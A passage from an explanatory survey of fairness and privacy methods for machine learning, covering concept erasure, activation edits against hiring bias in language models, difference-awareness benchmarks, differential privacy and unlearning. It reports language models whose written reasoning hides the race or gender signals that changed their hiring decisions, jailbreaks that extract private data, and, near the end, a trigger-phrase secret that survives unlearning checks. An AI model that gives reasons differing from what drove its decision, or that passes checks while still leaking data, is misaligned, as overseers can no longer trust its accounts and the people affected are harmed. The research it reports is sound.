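| GPT-2 | about 58% | 56–65% | about 70% |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 57% | 50–70% | about 76% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | about 63% | 66–74% | about 81% |

The higher figures for Obliviator mostly come from a version that uses the profession labels during erasure, which the rival method doesn't need. A competing team made these measurements. Some information about gender remained in all four cases, most clearly for Llama.

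Simai and colleagues also prove a theorem about when nonlinear erasure is perfect. They assume that a representation X is determined by two independent factors, the attribute C and everything else, U. An encoder turns X into Z, and a decoder tries to rebuild X from Z and C. If the reconstruction is perfect and Z is independent of C, then

I(X;Z) = H(X|C) = H(U),

so Z has lost the attribute and nothing else.

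Independence is a premise of this theorem, so the theorem can't establish that a trained encoder has achieved it. Its conclusion is that, given independence, perfect reconstruction rules out any unnecessary loss of information. Simai and colleagues train their system to reduce reconstruction error and HSIC together, and they state that training isn't guaranteed to reach the ideal conditions. The evidence for any particular trained encoder is therefore empirical.

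The assumption that C and U are independent is also unrealistic for most demographic attributes. Profession, for example, is correlated with gender. In a simulation where the researchers gradually made C depend on one part of U, a new classifier still did no better than chance at recovering C. As the dependence grew, the encoder lost more of that part of U but kept the rest.

Another of their experiments, on toxic language, shows how much a test's result can depend on what the tester knows. One existing method edits representations so that toxic and non-toxic text have the same mean and the same spread. After the edit, a new classifier identified toxic text with 71.3% accuracy, down from 86.8%. But because the edit was reversible, it made the information harder to find without removing any of it. When the researchers undid the edit with the published formula, accuracy rose to 84.9%.

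### A bound on every later classifier

A representation that isn't perfectly independent of the attribute may still be acceptable if someone can bound the remaining gap. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents FRG, a system that lets the user choose a maximum gap ε and a failure probability δ. FRG aims to ensure that, with probability at least 1 − δ, no classifier trained on the representation has a gap larger than ε.

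FRG divides the data into two parts. It uses the first to train a candidate representation, and then an adversary that predicts the group from that representation. It then measures the adversary's gap on the second part, which wasn't used to train either network, and computes an upper confidence limit on the gap. If the limit is at most ε, FRG releases the representation. Otherwise it reports that it found no solution. It doesn't try another candidate, because repeated attempts would make it more likely that a bad representation passes by luck.

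Suppose the second part contains 1,000 people from each group, and the adversary predicts "group 1" for 52% of group 1 and 48% of group 0. The measured gap is 4 points, with a standard error of about 2.2 points. With δ = 0.1, the upper limit is about 7.7 points, so the representation passes if ε is 8 points but fails if ε is 4 points.

This guarantee is statistical and assumes that future applicants come from the same population as the data and that the sample is large enough for a standard test. It also has the same weakness as LAFTR's theorem, because the proof requires the best possible adversary and FRG trains only an approximate one. If a better adversary exists, the confidence limit is valid for the gap that FRG measured but may not cover every classifier.

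Luo and colleagues ran FRG 20 times for each setting on three datasets, with the failure limit δ set to 0.1. FRG stayed within the chosen gap at least 90% of the time and returned a representation at least 90% of the time. Earlier methods exceeded the gap more often or gave less accurate predictions. Twenty runs are too few to confirm that the failure rate is within 10%, because even 20 runs without a failure would be consistent with a rate of up to about 14%.

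FARE, one of the earlier methods, restricts the representation to a limited number of values. The best adversary is then a table showing which group is overrepresented at each value, so finding it doesn't depend on training a neural network. But FARE's certified limits were often several times larger than the gaps the researchers were aiming for.

### Editing race and gender inside a language model

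Most of these experiments train a small classifier on a fixed representation. Karvonen and Marks instead edited language models while the models made hiring decisions, in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, the study that found anti-bias prompts unreliable.

They tested the models on 111 real résumés from information technology workers. They changed the name to suggest a Black or White, male or female candidate and asked each model whether to offer an interview. Every prompt contained one of four warnings against bias. The warnings stopped working once the prompt contained realistic details about the employer, such as its culture statement. An instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates could also bring the bias back, and gaps in interview rates reached 12 percentage points. The gaps always favored Black candidates over White ones and women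 over men.

The gaps appeared in commercial models (GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) as well as open ones. Meta's culture statement includes language about diversity, which might have explained the direction of the bias, but deleting that language left gaps of similar size.

The gaps depended on small changes to the task. With Meta's statement in the prompt, the three commercial models favored Black candidates by 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no, but showed no measurable gap when they explained their reasoning first. The gap returned when the researchers added an instruction to be highly selective. They used the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet for that test because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected almost everyone.

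Removing the names didn't solve the problem. Karvonen and Marks added a line to anonymized résumés saying the candidate belonged to a college's alumni technology network. Four open models favored candidates from Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, over those from Georgetown and Emory, which are mostly White. A college can also suggest prestige or other qualities, so this alone doesn't prove that the models were reacting to race. But an edit to the models' internal representations, aimed at race and derived from different data, greatly reduced the gap.

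Karvonen and Marks found no sign of the bias in the models' written reasoning. Neither a keyword search nor a review by GPT-4o found any mention of race or gender as a factor. They then examined Claude 4 Sonnet in a setting where it interviewed Black and female candidates 10 to 11 points more often. For 63 résumés, changing the demographic signals changed the decision, and again the reasoning never mentioned those signals. In one case the model accepted "Tamika Williams" on the stated grounds that her government experience would transfer to a private company. It rejected "Todd Baker", who had the same résumé, and gave that experience as one of the reasons.

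### How the edit works

Karvonen and Marks ran the model on artificial scenarios, such as hiring and credit decisions. At each layer, they averaged the tokens' vectors (their lists of numbers) separately for each group. Call the averages r₊ and r₋. They subtracted r₋ from r₊, divided each entry by its standard deviation, and scaled the result to length one. This gives a direction u along which the groups differ. The midpoint between the groups along that direction is

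b = ½(r₊·u + r₋·u).

When the model later processes a résumé, the edit replaces each vector v with

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u.

If the groups average 3 and 1 along u, the midpoint is 2. Vectors at 2.7 and 0.9 both move to 2, while their components perpendicular to u stay the same. The researchers did this for race and gender together, at every token and every layer. Setting the value to zero instead of the midpoint worked for two of the models in early tests, but it left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers.

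The edit reduced the gaps to less than 1 percentage point in most tests and less than 2.5 in all of them, including the test with colleges. Accuracy on MMLU fell by 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B, 0.5 for Gemma 2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma 3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma 3 12B.

When the prompts had little context, overall acceptance rates changed by at most 1.8 points, but in the realistic setting Gemma 3 12B's rate rose from 53.5% to 67.0%. Karvonen and Marks attribute changes in this setting mainly to the correction of bias, but this rise is too large for that to be the main cause. If two equally large groups move to a single rate between their old ones, the average changes by at most half the gap, or about 6 points here, so the edit must also have made the model more lenient overall.

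### Why the edit is not a guarantee

The edit is stronger than a prompt because it doesn't depend on the model following an instruction. It worked in every setting the researchers tried, but it removes only one direction per attribute from each layer. A pattern like the XOR example would survive the edit, and a later layer could use it because the later layers are nonlinear.

The edit doesn't generally meet LEACE's condition for linear erasure either. Dividing by the standard deviations usually turns u away from the line between the two group averages, so removing u leaves part of the difference between those averages. If the race and gender directions aren't perpendicular, correcting for both at the same time adds another error, because each correction shifts the other.

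Researchers also have to test how well the edit carries over to new inputs. The directions came from artificial scenarios but also worked on real résumés and college names, which is good evidence that they capture something general. But in an earlier study that Karvonen and Marks cite, Nguyen and Tan erased race-related information from two smaller models and removed only about half of the bias. Their method also carried over poorly to differently worded prompts.

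The tests covered only Black and White, male and female candidates, and mostly left out detailed job descriptions. Karvonen and Marks tried to remove only the influence of race and gender on the models' decisions, not every trace of them from the models. Other attributes may be worth checking too, since in Chand and colleagues' experiments, methods that subtract a bias direction sometimes worsened biases they weren't aimed at. The edit requires access to a model's internal vectors, so Karvonen and Marks could apply it only to the open models. An employer that uses a commercial model over the internet would need the developer to make the change.

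## What is lost when a model cannot respond to a difference?

Erasing gender from a hiring model removes information the model shouldn't need, but doctors often need to know a patient's sex. The World Health Organization's cutoff for anemia is 13 grams of hemoglobin per deciliter of blood for men and 12 for women who aren't pregnant, so a man with a reading of 12.5 has anemia and a woman with the same reading doesn't. A diagnostic model that is invariant to sex must give both patients the same answer, so it will be wrong about one of them.

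If a model f is invariant to a transformation g, then f(g·x) = f(x) for every input x. When the right answers to x and g·x differ, no setting of the weights can get both right.

### Medical questions

The patient's race or sex doesn't change the answer to most health questions. Of the 1,144 pairs of health prompts in Demir and colleagues' dataset, their AI labeler marked only 87 (7.6%) as needing different answers.

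Ignoring sex in the remaining cases can hurt patients. Khan and Vaidean (2026), in *GPT-4 improves sex-specificity in cardiovascular patient education but may perpetuate gender biases*, note that handouts on preventing heart disease often leave out clinically important differences between men and women. They had GPT-4 rewrite seven handouts for a 55-year-old man and a 55-year-old woman. As their title indicates, the new versions were more specific to each sex but risked adding stereotypes.

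Models sometimes overlook a difference that matters and sometimes rely on one they should ignore. *Evaluating anti-LGBTQIA+ medical bias in large language models* describes a model that overlooked a transgender man's sex at birth and recommended freezing sperm when he was considering testosterone. The same study found models defending the use of race in estimates of kidney function. Doctors used to adjust those estimates upward for Black patients, which could make their kidneys look healthier than they were. US guidelines dropped the adjustment in 2021.

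*Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage* (2026) gave three models identical neurological symptoms and changed only the patient's age and gender. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent 25-year-old men to the emergency room in 96.7% of 30 runs and women of the same age in 6.7%. GPT-5.4-mini's figures were 66.7% and 6.7%. The gap disappeared at age 65. The models rated the symptoms as about equally severe for everyone, which makes such different advice hard to justify, even though a patient's sex can legitimately change which diagnosis is most likely.

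A model's own assessment of whether a patient's sex matters may not be reliable either. In *Gender Bias in Large Language Models for Healthcare* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B rated the patient's sex as relevant in 30.8% of cardiology cases when the model had a male persona and in 23.1% when it had a female one. GPT-4.1 was more consistent.

### The difference awareness benchmark

Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 reward a model for ignoring every difference between groups. They built eight datasets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions each. The right answer distinguishes between two groups in half of each dataset and treats them alike in the other half.

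One question describes a clothing store that bans headwear and asks what it may forbid a job applicant to wear: a baseball cap, a hijab or neither. The answer is the cap, because US law requires employers to reasonably accommodate religion.

Four of the datasets are descriptive, with answers based on facts such as the law or employment statistics. The other four are normative and rest on values. One of these asks whether there should be extra efforts to recruit Black or White Americans into a given occupation, and its answer key favors such efforts where Black Americans are underrepresented. Many people would reject that key, and Wang and colleagues advise users to choose datasets whose values they accept and not to average across the datasets. None of the datasets covers medicine.

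The benchmark has two scores. Let A be the number of questions, out of the 1,000 that call for a distinction, on which the model picks the right group. Let W be the number of equal-treatment questions on which it wrongly picks a group. Then

difference awareness = A / 1,000

contextual awareness = A / (A + W).

A model with A = 600 and W = 200 scores 0.6 and 0.75 on the two measures. Random guessing scores about a third on both. A model that always answers "no difference" scores zero on difference awareness.

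Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 on two popular fairness benchmarks but rarely above 0.75 on the new ones. More capable models had higher contextual awareness but not higher difference awareness. The researchers also used four different prompts to instruct models to be unbiased, which lowered difference awareness in nearly every case, even on factual questions. For example, a model that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation would deny it when given such a prompt.

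### Newer models

Tang, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran the benchmark on newer models in *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores*. They presented each question in 22 formats, changing how the options were labeled and whether the model gave its answer before or after its reasons. The table shows the lowest and highest difference awareness across the formats.

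| Dataset | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Religion by country | 0.20–0.30 | 0.24–0.29 |
| Groups' shares of occupations | 0.85–0.90 | 0.62–0.87 |
| US law | 0.75–0.79 | 0.81–0.86 |
| Asylum claims | 0.46–0.68 | 0.60–0.74 |
| Harmful assumptions | 0.14–0.40 | 0.51–0.64 |
| Harmful phrases | 0.26–0.55 | 0.34–0.58 |
| Affirmative action | 0.70–0.88 | 0.76–0.97 |
| Cultural appropriation | 0.47–0.61 | 0.68–0.85 |

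On harmful assumptions, GPT-5.5's contextual awareness was at least 0.96. When it distinguished between groups, it was almost always right to do so, so nearly all its errors came from treating groups alike. The wide ranges are a reason to distrust any single score. For a typical model and dataset, the format accounted for 90% of the variation in difference awareness, but that figure compares the format only with chance variation between repeated runs, not with differences between models.

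Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* that models can recognize relevant differences but fall back on equal treatment because it is easier. They tested a two-stage prompt that has the model decide whether group membership matters before answering. The table compares this prompt with two others, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna on the affirmative action questions. The middle column is derived from the other two.

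| GPT-5.6-Luna, affirmative action | Right when the key favors one group | Right when the key favors neither | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 76.8% | 44.0% | 60.4% |
| Told to be unbiased and avoid stereotypes | 4.8% | 100% | 52.4% |
| Two-stage prompt | 89.7% | 14.0% | 51.9% |

Both prompts lowered the model's overall accuracy. The instruction to be unbiased made it treat the groups alike almost every time, while the two-stage prompt made it favor one almost every time. In the first stage, the model decided that group membership mattered for 96.7% of the questions, though it mattered for only half. The two-stage prompt did better on harmful assumptions, where it raised GPT-5.6-Luna's overall accuracy from 57.1% to 68.9%. But Zhang and colleagues base their main result on difference awareness alone, and a model can raise that score by making more distinctions, whether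 or not they are correct.

Training can teach some of this judgment. In *DART*, Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3 8B to decide whether a question calls for distinguishing between groups and to explain why. Its accuracy rose from 39.0% to 68.8%. Almost all of the gain came from questions that call for equal treatment, because the original model had tended to treat group differences as relevant whatever the question.

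As the model's decisions improved, some of its explanations became more harmful. The trained model was asked whether a Catholic diocese could prefer Catholics when hiring a director of religious education. It correctly answered yes but added that Catholics have "superior moral understanding". Further training on safer explanations reduced such cases by 72.6%. But Pan and colleagues took the corrected cases from the test set, so the improvement may be smaller on new questions.

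Demir and colleagues trained a model for invariance only where demographics shouldn't matter. On prompts where demographics should matter, the quality of its open-ended answers held steady, whereas it fell under ordinary reinforcement learning. But with their best objective, the model got fewer of the benchmark's difference questions right than the ordinarily trained model did.

### The price of equal rates

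Demographic parity constrains approval rates instead of individual answers, and it can force errors too. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved a lower limit on them. A group's base rate, p, is the share of its members for whom "yes" is the correct answer, such as borrowers who would repay a loan. If a yes-or-no classifier approves two groups at the same rate, their error rates satisfy

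Err₀ + Err₁ ≥ |p₀ − p₁|.

Suppose that 50% of group 0 and 30% of group 1 would repay a loan, and a lender approves 40% of each group. Then at least 10% of group 0 are rejected even though they would repay, and at least 10% of group 1 are approved even though they will default. If the lender approves a share r of each group instead, the error rates are at least |0.5 − r| and |0.3 − r|, which add up to at least 20 percentage points for any r. At r = 50%, group 0 can have no errors, but group 1 has an error rate of at least 20%. At r = 30%, the reverse is true. So if the lender approves the same share of each group, at least one group must have an error rate of 10% or more, regardless of the model's architecture or whether group membership is one of its inputs.

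The total number of errors can still be small if one group is small. If group 1 makes up a tenth of applicants, approving half of everyone could in principle produce an overall error rate of 2%, with every error in group 1.

Allowing a gap in approval rates lowers the limit by the size of the gap. Approving 50% of group 0 and 40% of group 1 would satisfy the four-fifths rule of thumb and require errors of only 10 points. How a designer relaxes parity also matters. Generali Lince and colleagues compare two penalties for models that predict a number. One moves predictions across the whole population toward a compromise, and the other enforces parity for only some people.

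The limit has no effect if the base rates are equal. It may also add no errors if the model is already inaccurate. If each group has an error rate of 15%, the two rates sum to 30 points, so the theorem doesn't rule out reaching parity without additional errors.

It can also mislead if the labels are biased. Suppose half the workers in each group do good work, but prejudiced managers gave bad ratings to two fifths of the good workers in group 1. The recorded base rate is then 30% in group 1 and 50% in the other group. A model that identified good workers perfectly would select half of each group and satisfy demographic parity. Measured against the ratings, it would have a 20% error rate in group 1, but only because those ratings were wrong.

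### Why a model can't satisfy every criterion

A lender might instead want its scores to be *calibrated*, so that in each group, 80% of the people with a score of 80% repay. It might also want equal error rates, so that people who would repay have the same chance of rejection in both groups, and people who would default have the same chance of approval. These two aims conflict when the groups repay at different rates.

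In this example, each group has 60 applicants, and the base rates are again 50% and 30%.

| | Score of 80% | Score of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Group 0 | 24 repay, 6 default | 6 repay, 24 default |
| Group 1 | 8 repay, 2 default | 10 repay, 40 default |

The scores are calibrated in both groups. If the lender approves everyone with a score of 80%, it rejects 6 of the 30 good borrowers in group 0 (20%) and 10 of the 18 in group 1 (56%). It approves 20% of the bad borrowers in group 0 and 5% of those in group 1.

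Kleinberg and colleagues proved in 2016 that better scores can't fix this unless they are perfect. Suppose that good borrowers have the same average score, m₁, in both groups, and that bad borrowers have the same average score, m₀. Calibration makes a group's average score equal its base rate, so

p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀ = p, or equivalently p(1 − m₁) = (1 − p)m₀.

For p = 0.5, this gives 1 − m₁ = m₀. For p = 0.3, it gives 0.3(1 − m₁) = 0.7m₀. Both equations can hold only if m₀ = 0 and m₁ = 1, which is perfect prediction. Chouldechova proved a similar result for yes-or-no decisions.

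This conflict was behind a 2016 dispute over COMPAS, a tool that some US courts use to predict reoffending. The news organization ProPublica showed that among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black defendants high-risk more often than White ones. The tool's developer replied that a given score meant about the same risk for both groups.

Adding demographic parity makes the problem worse, because even a perfect model would approve 50% of one group and 30% of the other. A model that approves everyone has equal approval rates and equal error rates, but approved applicants have a 50% chance of repaying in one group and a 30% chance in the other. No architecture can therefore guarantee all three criteria when base rates differ, so the designer has to choose among them.

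### Excessive invariance in image classifiers

Changing an image too slightly for people to notice can make an image classifier mislabel it. A common defense is to train the classifier to give the same answer for every image within some distance of the original, sometimes with a mathematical proof that it does. But a change within that distance may alter what the image shows, making the same answer wrong.

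In 2018, Jacobsen and colleagues showed that they could change the content of almost any image without changing a network's internal activations. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues altered handwritten digits enough that people saw a different digit, but so little that some classifiers provably gave the same answer. Defenses against the original problem, in which a classifier's answer changes although people see the same thing, made classifiers worse at detecting changes that alter what people see.

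Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues later measured the distances between images of different classes in standard datasets and found them large enough for a classifier to be both accurate and robust to changes of the size usually tested. Their result doesn't rule out cases like Tramèr's, because the altered digits weren't in any dataset. In 2023, Feather and colleagues generated images and sounds that produced nearly the same activations in a network as natural ones. When the activations were matched in the network's late layers, people often couldn't recognize the generated images and sounds. Training the network to resist adversarial changes made them easier to recognize but didn't remove the mismatch between the network and people.

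Similarly, consistency training made language models less responsive to users' correct suggestions as well as to wrong ones.

### Monotonic networks

Sometimes a designer knows which way an input should push the answer but not how far. An additional on-time payment, for instance, should never lower a credit score. The designer can then replace the invariance equation with an inequality,

f(g·x) ≥ f(x),

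where g raises one chosen input and leaves the others alone. A model with this property is *monotonic* in that input. Invariance is the special case in which the two sides are always equal.

A simple way to build such a network is to forbid negative weights. Each unit in a layer computes

h_j = σ(Σ_i w_ji x_i + b_j),

where the w's are weights, b_j is a constant and σ is a function that never decreases. If no weight is negative, raising an input can't lower any of these sums, so it can't lower any unit's output. The same argument applies to the next layer, and so on up to the final score. To keep the weights from going negative, the designer can have the network learn numbers v and use w = v². The property then holds for every value of v, which makes it a guarantee by construction. Inputs without a known direction can still have negative weights in the first layer.

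In this design, with the common choice σ(z) = max(0, z), the score can only curve upward as the input rises, so the network can't learn that a tenth on-time payment matters less than the first. Joseph Sill's 1998 design avoids this limit by computing many non-decreasing linear functions, taking the largest in each of several groups, and then taking the smallest of those. The smaller of 5x and 20, for example, rises until x = 4 and then levels off. Sill proved that such networks can approximate any continuous monotonic function.

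Serena Wang and Maya Gupta proposed using monotonicity constraints in 2020 to enforce ethical rules such as "do not penalize good attributes". An unconstrained model might learn from a few unusual examples that a higher test score lowers an applicant's chances. A monotonicity constraint rules this out, which also means that applicants can't gain by understating a qualification. Other researchers applied monotonicity to malware detection in 2018, so that attackers can't make a malicious program look safer by adding harmless features to it.

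A monotonic model can still discriminate. It can give two groups different scores for the same qualifications, or rely on proxies, as long as each chosen input moves the score in the required direction. The guarantee covers only changes to that input with the others held fixed, so a raise that comes with a longer commute might still lower someone's score.

The method also needs inputs that are numbers or categories with a natural order. A language model receives "12.5" as pieces of text, so making its weights positive wouldn't make it respond to larger numbers in a consistent direction. A designer could use a program to extract the number and pass it to a monotonic scorer, but the guarantee would then depend on the program extracting the number correctly, as the masked résumé depends on its parser.

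A monotonic model for diagnosing anemia could guarantee that a lower hemoglobin reading never makes the diagnosis less likely, while still learning different cutoffs for men and women. The same constraint would be a mistake in a model of overall health, because very high hemoglobin is dangerous too.

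## What does privacy by construction guarantee that privacy training does not?

Language models can repeat parts of their training data word for word, including people's phone numbers and home addresses. The strictest way to prevent this would be to require training to produce the same model with or without any given record. But then the model couldn't learn anything from the data. Removing the records one at a time would never change the model, so it would be the same as one trained on no data.

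Differential privacy, the guarantee about training procedures mentioned earlier, relaxes the requirement by allowing each record a limited influence on which model a partly random training process produces.

### The definition

A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

for every set S of possible models and every two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record. The number ε (epsilon) limits how much the record can multiply a probability. The number δ (delta), usually tiny, allows for rare outcomes that exceed that limit. With both at zero, the definition becomes exact invariance.

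Suppose ε is 2 and δ is small enough to ignore. An observer thinks a particular record is 1% likely to be in the data, or odds of 1 to 99. By Bayes' rule, examining the model can multiply those odds by at most e², or about 7.4, which would raise the probability to about 7%. But an observer who started at 50% could end at 88%, so the same ε offers less protection against someone who already has good reason to suspect the record is there.

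Che, Xu and Yuan (2026), in *Memorization Is Not Extraction*, give a similar limit on the chance of extracting a secret. If an attacker could guess the secret with probability κ without the model, access to the model raises that chance to at most e^ε·κ + δ. With ε at 2, the chance of recovering a random nine-digit number rises from one in a billion to at most about seven in a billion. But if the attacker could already guess the secret one time in ten, the limit is 74%.

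The guarantee also holds whatever people later do with the model. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) explains that using the trained weights counts as post-processing, which can't weaken the guarantee. This resembles the data-processing inequality, and it means no jailbreak can get around the limit. A model that has only learned to refuse requests for private data lacks this protection.

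### Clipping, noise and accounting

Developers usually obtain the guarantee with DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent). An ordinary training step computes a gradient for each example in a batch. The gradient is a list of numbers showing how to change the model's weights to reduce the error on that example. The step then changes the weights according to the average gradient. An unusual example can have a very large gradient and so a large effect on the model.

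DP-SGD first clips each example's gradient g to a maximum length C:

g̃ = g · min(1, C / ‖g‖).

If the clipping limit C is 1, the gradient (3, 4), whose length is 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8). Gradients shorter than C stay the same. After clipping, adding or removing one example can't change the sum of the batch's gradients by more than C.

The method then adds random noise from a normal distribution with standard deviation σC to every entry of that total. Next, it divides the result by the batch size and updates the weights. Because the noise is similar in size to the largest contribution any example can make, the update gives only weak evidence about whether a particular example was in the batch.

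The last part is accounting, which adds up the privacy loss over all the steps. *Protecting User Prompts Via Character-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) gives the simplest rule, that t procedures with the same ε have a combined ε of at most tε. This bound is far too loose for a language model. Google's VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter model released in September 2025, took 100,000 training steps. Even if each step had an ε of only 0.1, the rule would give a total of 10,000, which is too high to guarantee any meaningful privacy.

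Better accounting uses the fact that each batch is a small random sample, so any one example is absent from nearly every step, and an observer can't tell which steps included it. The accounting software also tracks how the possible privacy losses combine across steps, instead of adding up the worst cases, and converts the result to ε and δ at the end.

*VaultGemma* (Sinha and McKenna, 2025) reports that private training works best with a much smaller model and much larger batches than developers would otherwise choose. The noise added during training doesn't grow with the batch, so it has less effect in larger batches. VaultGemma's batches contained about 518,000 sequences on average.

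The proof covers only the parts of the system that follow this procedure. VaultGemma uses a tokenizer that Google built earlier without differential privacy, so the guarantee doesn't cover anything the tokenizer's vocabulary might reveal. The US government's guidance, *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and Lefkovitz, 2025), uses the term "privacy hazards" for pitfalls that arise when developers put the mathematics into practice.

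DP-SGD may also protect against a stronger attacker than most developers face. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* points out that DP-SGD defends against someone who holds the model's weights, while many deployed models expose only their outputs.

### What counts as one record

The guarantee means little without a definition of a record. The technical report *VaultGemma* (2025) defines it as a sequence of 1,024 tokens, roughly 800 words. Google split long documents into several sequences and packed short ones together. A person's medical history might therefore fill several sequences, each counted as a separate record.

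If the same information appears in k records, the limit on what an observer can learn from all of them rises from ε to kε. When ε is 2, an observer who starts out 1% confident can become at most 7% confident with one copy, 36% with two, and 80% with three. Some documents appear in VaultGemma's data up to seven times, and the guarantee treats the copies as separate records, so with seven copies the limit is above 99.9%.

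Actual leakage can be much lower than the limit. Che and colleagues planted secrets in the training data of a small open model, Pythia-410m, repeating each up to eight times. When they trained the model with differential privacy, they measured no memorization and extracted no secrets in any of 28 settings, with ε between 0.05 and 16. Without differential privacy, their memorization score rose from 0.007 for one copy of a secret to 0.552 for eight.

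Developers can instead protect everything one user contributed. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) calls this perhaps the most meaningful unit to protect but warns that secrets can still leak. For example, if ten colleagues email one another the same password, removing any one person's messages leaves copies in the others' messages.

Other harms don't depend on whether a person's record is in the data. Dwork (2011) gives the example of Mary, a smoker whose insurance premiums rise after a study finds that smoking causes cancer. Her premiums would have risen whether or not she took part. Differential privacy is designed to allow such findings, since they are the purpose of the research. It therefore doesn't stop a model from inferring someone's illness from their age, job and habits, much as a lender's model can infer race from a neighborhood.

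The guarantee also doesn't cover anything a user or developer puts in the prompt, such as a password given to an AI agent. *Protecting User Prompts Via Character-Level Differential Privacy* addresses prompts separately, with a form of differential privacy that users apply to their text before sending it.

### VaultGemma

Google trained VaultGemma with differential privacy from the beginning, for an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Many developers apply differential privacy only during fine-tuning, which leaves the original training data unprotected.

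To test for memorization, Google gave the model 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and checked whether it produced the next 50. The model produced no exact copies and no near copies, defined as text within 10% of the original. All the ordinary Gemma models had detectable memorization.

Training VaultGemma with a privacy guarantee made it less capable. The table compares its scores with those of Google's ordinary Gemma 3 model of the same size and OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019.

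| Benchmark | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (completing everyday scenes) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 68.0 | 77.4 | 70.5 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 62.0 | 68.8 | 61.8 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Sinha and McKenna describe the result as comparable to ordinary models from about five years earlier. The largest gap is on trivia, which makes sense because a trivia answer may appear in only a few documents. Gemma 3 also has a newer design and training recipe, so privacy doesn't explain the whole difference.

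The memorization test was weaker than it looked because most text in a random sample appears only once or a few times in the training data, and models rarely memorize such text anyway. Diwan, Wang and Alabi tested about 14,500 sequences that appear at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of training text, in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B, a larger model trained on the same mixture of data without differential privacy. In one case, VaultGemma produced the second half of a long random-looking code when given the first half.

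Diwan and colleagues note that this doesn't contradict the proof, because five or more copies raise the limit far above ε = 2. Nobody outside Google can check which of the sequences were in VaultGemma's training data, or how often they appeared. Still, someone who heard only that the test had found no memorization might expect the model never to recite its training text.

No language model pretrained with differential privacy and larger than VaultGemma seems to have appeared by December 2026. In a June talk, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, Sinha (2026) still used VaultGemma as the evidence that the method works at production scale, then discussed private fine-tuning. Ha, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Private Data Leakage in LLMs with Whiteout*, think mainstream developers are unlikely to adopt private training in the foreseeable future because of its effects on quality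 and cost.

### Privacy and hallucination

*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) found that privately trained models tend to make something up when they haven't learned a fact, although a model could in principle say that it doesn't know.

Researchers had VaultGemma, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 3 1B and GPT-2 write Wikipedia articles from their titles. Another AI model split the text into separate claims and checked them against the real articles. On science topics, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 50.3% for Gemma 2 2B and 50.4% for Gemma 3 1B. GPT-2 scored 39.1%, about the same as VaultGemma, even though the articles were written after GPT-2's training data ended and VaultGemma had probably trained on them. On articles about AI, VaultGemma scored 43.2% and GPT-2 scored 27.7%.

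Private fine-tuning had a smaller effect. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, on recent articles that weren't in its original training data. On AI topics, ordinary fine-tuning raised the share of correct claims from 32.9% to 37.7%. With private fine-tuning at ε = 8, the share was 31.6%, no better than before fine-tuning. The automatic checker used to score the claims agreed only moderately with human reviewers, but the reviewers also found more unsupported claims in a privately trained model's articles.

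One likely cause is that the noise spreads a model's predictions over more words. If an ordinary model gives the right name a 60% chance, a private one might give it 20% and divide the rest among many wrong names. The private model still has to choose a word, so it is wrong more often.

The researchers also trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional places, to measure how often a fact must appear before a private model learns it. Without privacy, the model learned facts that appeared once in each of 15 passes over the data. With ε at 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass, or 900 times in all. With ε at 13 or below, the model learned none of the facts, even at that frequency.

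These thresholds come from a small set of facts, where the noise is large compared with what the model can learn from a batch. They don't carry over to VaultGemma, which answers some trivia questions correctly with an ε of only 2. Ramesh and colleagues didn't test whether further training could teach a private model to admit uncertainty, which might reduce the problem.

### Training a model to forget

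Most developers deal with private data after a model has learned it. They can train the model to refuse certain questions, but the information stays in the weights, and a jailbreak may extract it. They can also try *unlearning*, which usually means further training that makes the model worse at predicting the unwanted text. Ha and colleagues review studies in which people recovered supposedly forgotten information by rephrasing a question, briefly retraining the model on related text, or storing its weights at lower precision.

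Che and colleagues showed how an unlearned model can pass a check and still leak. They fine-tuned two open models, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, on data containing two secrets. The ordinary secret followed the opening words of its own document, while the other appeared only after an unrelated trigger phrase. They then used two unlearning methods to remove both secrets, continuing until the model passed a standard check, which prompts it with a document's opening words and looks for the secret in its answer.

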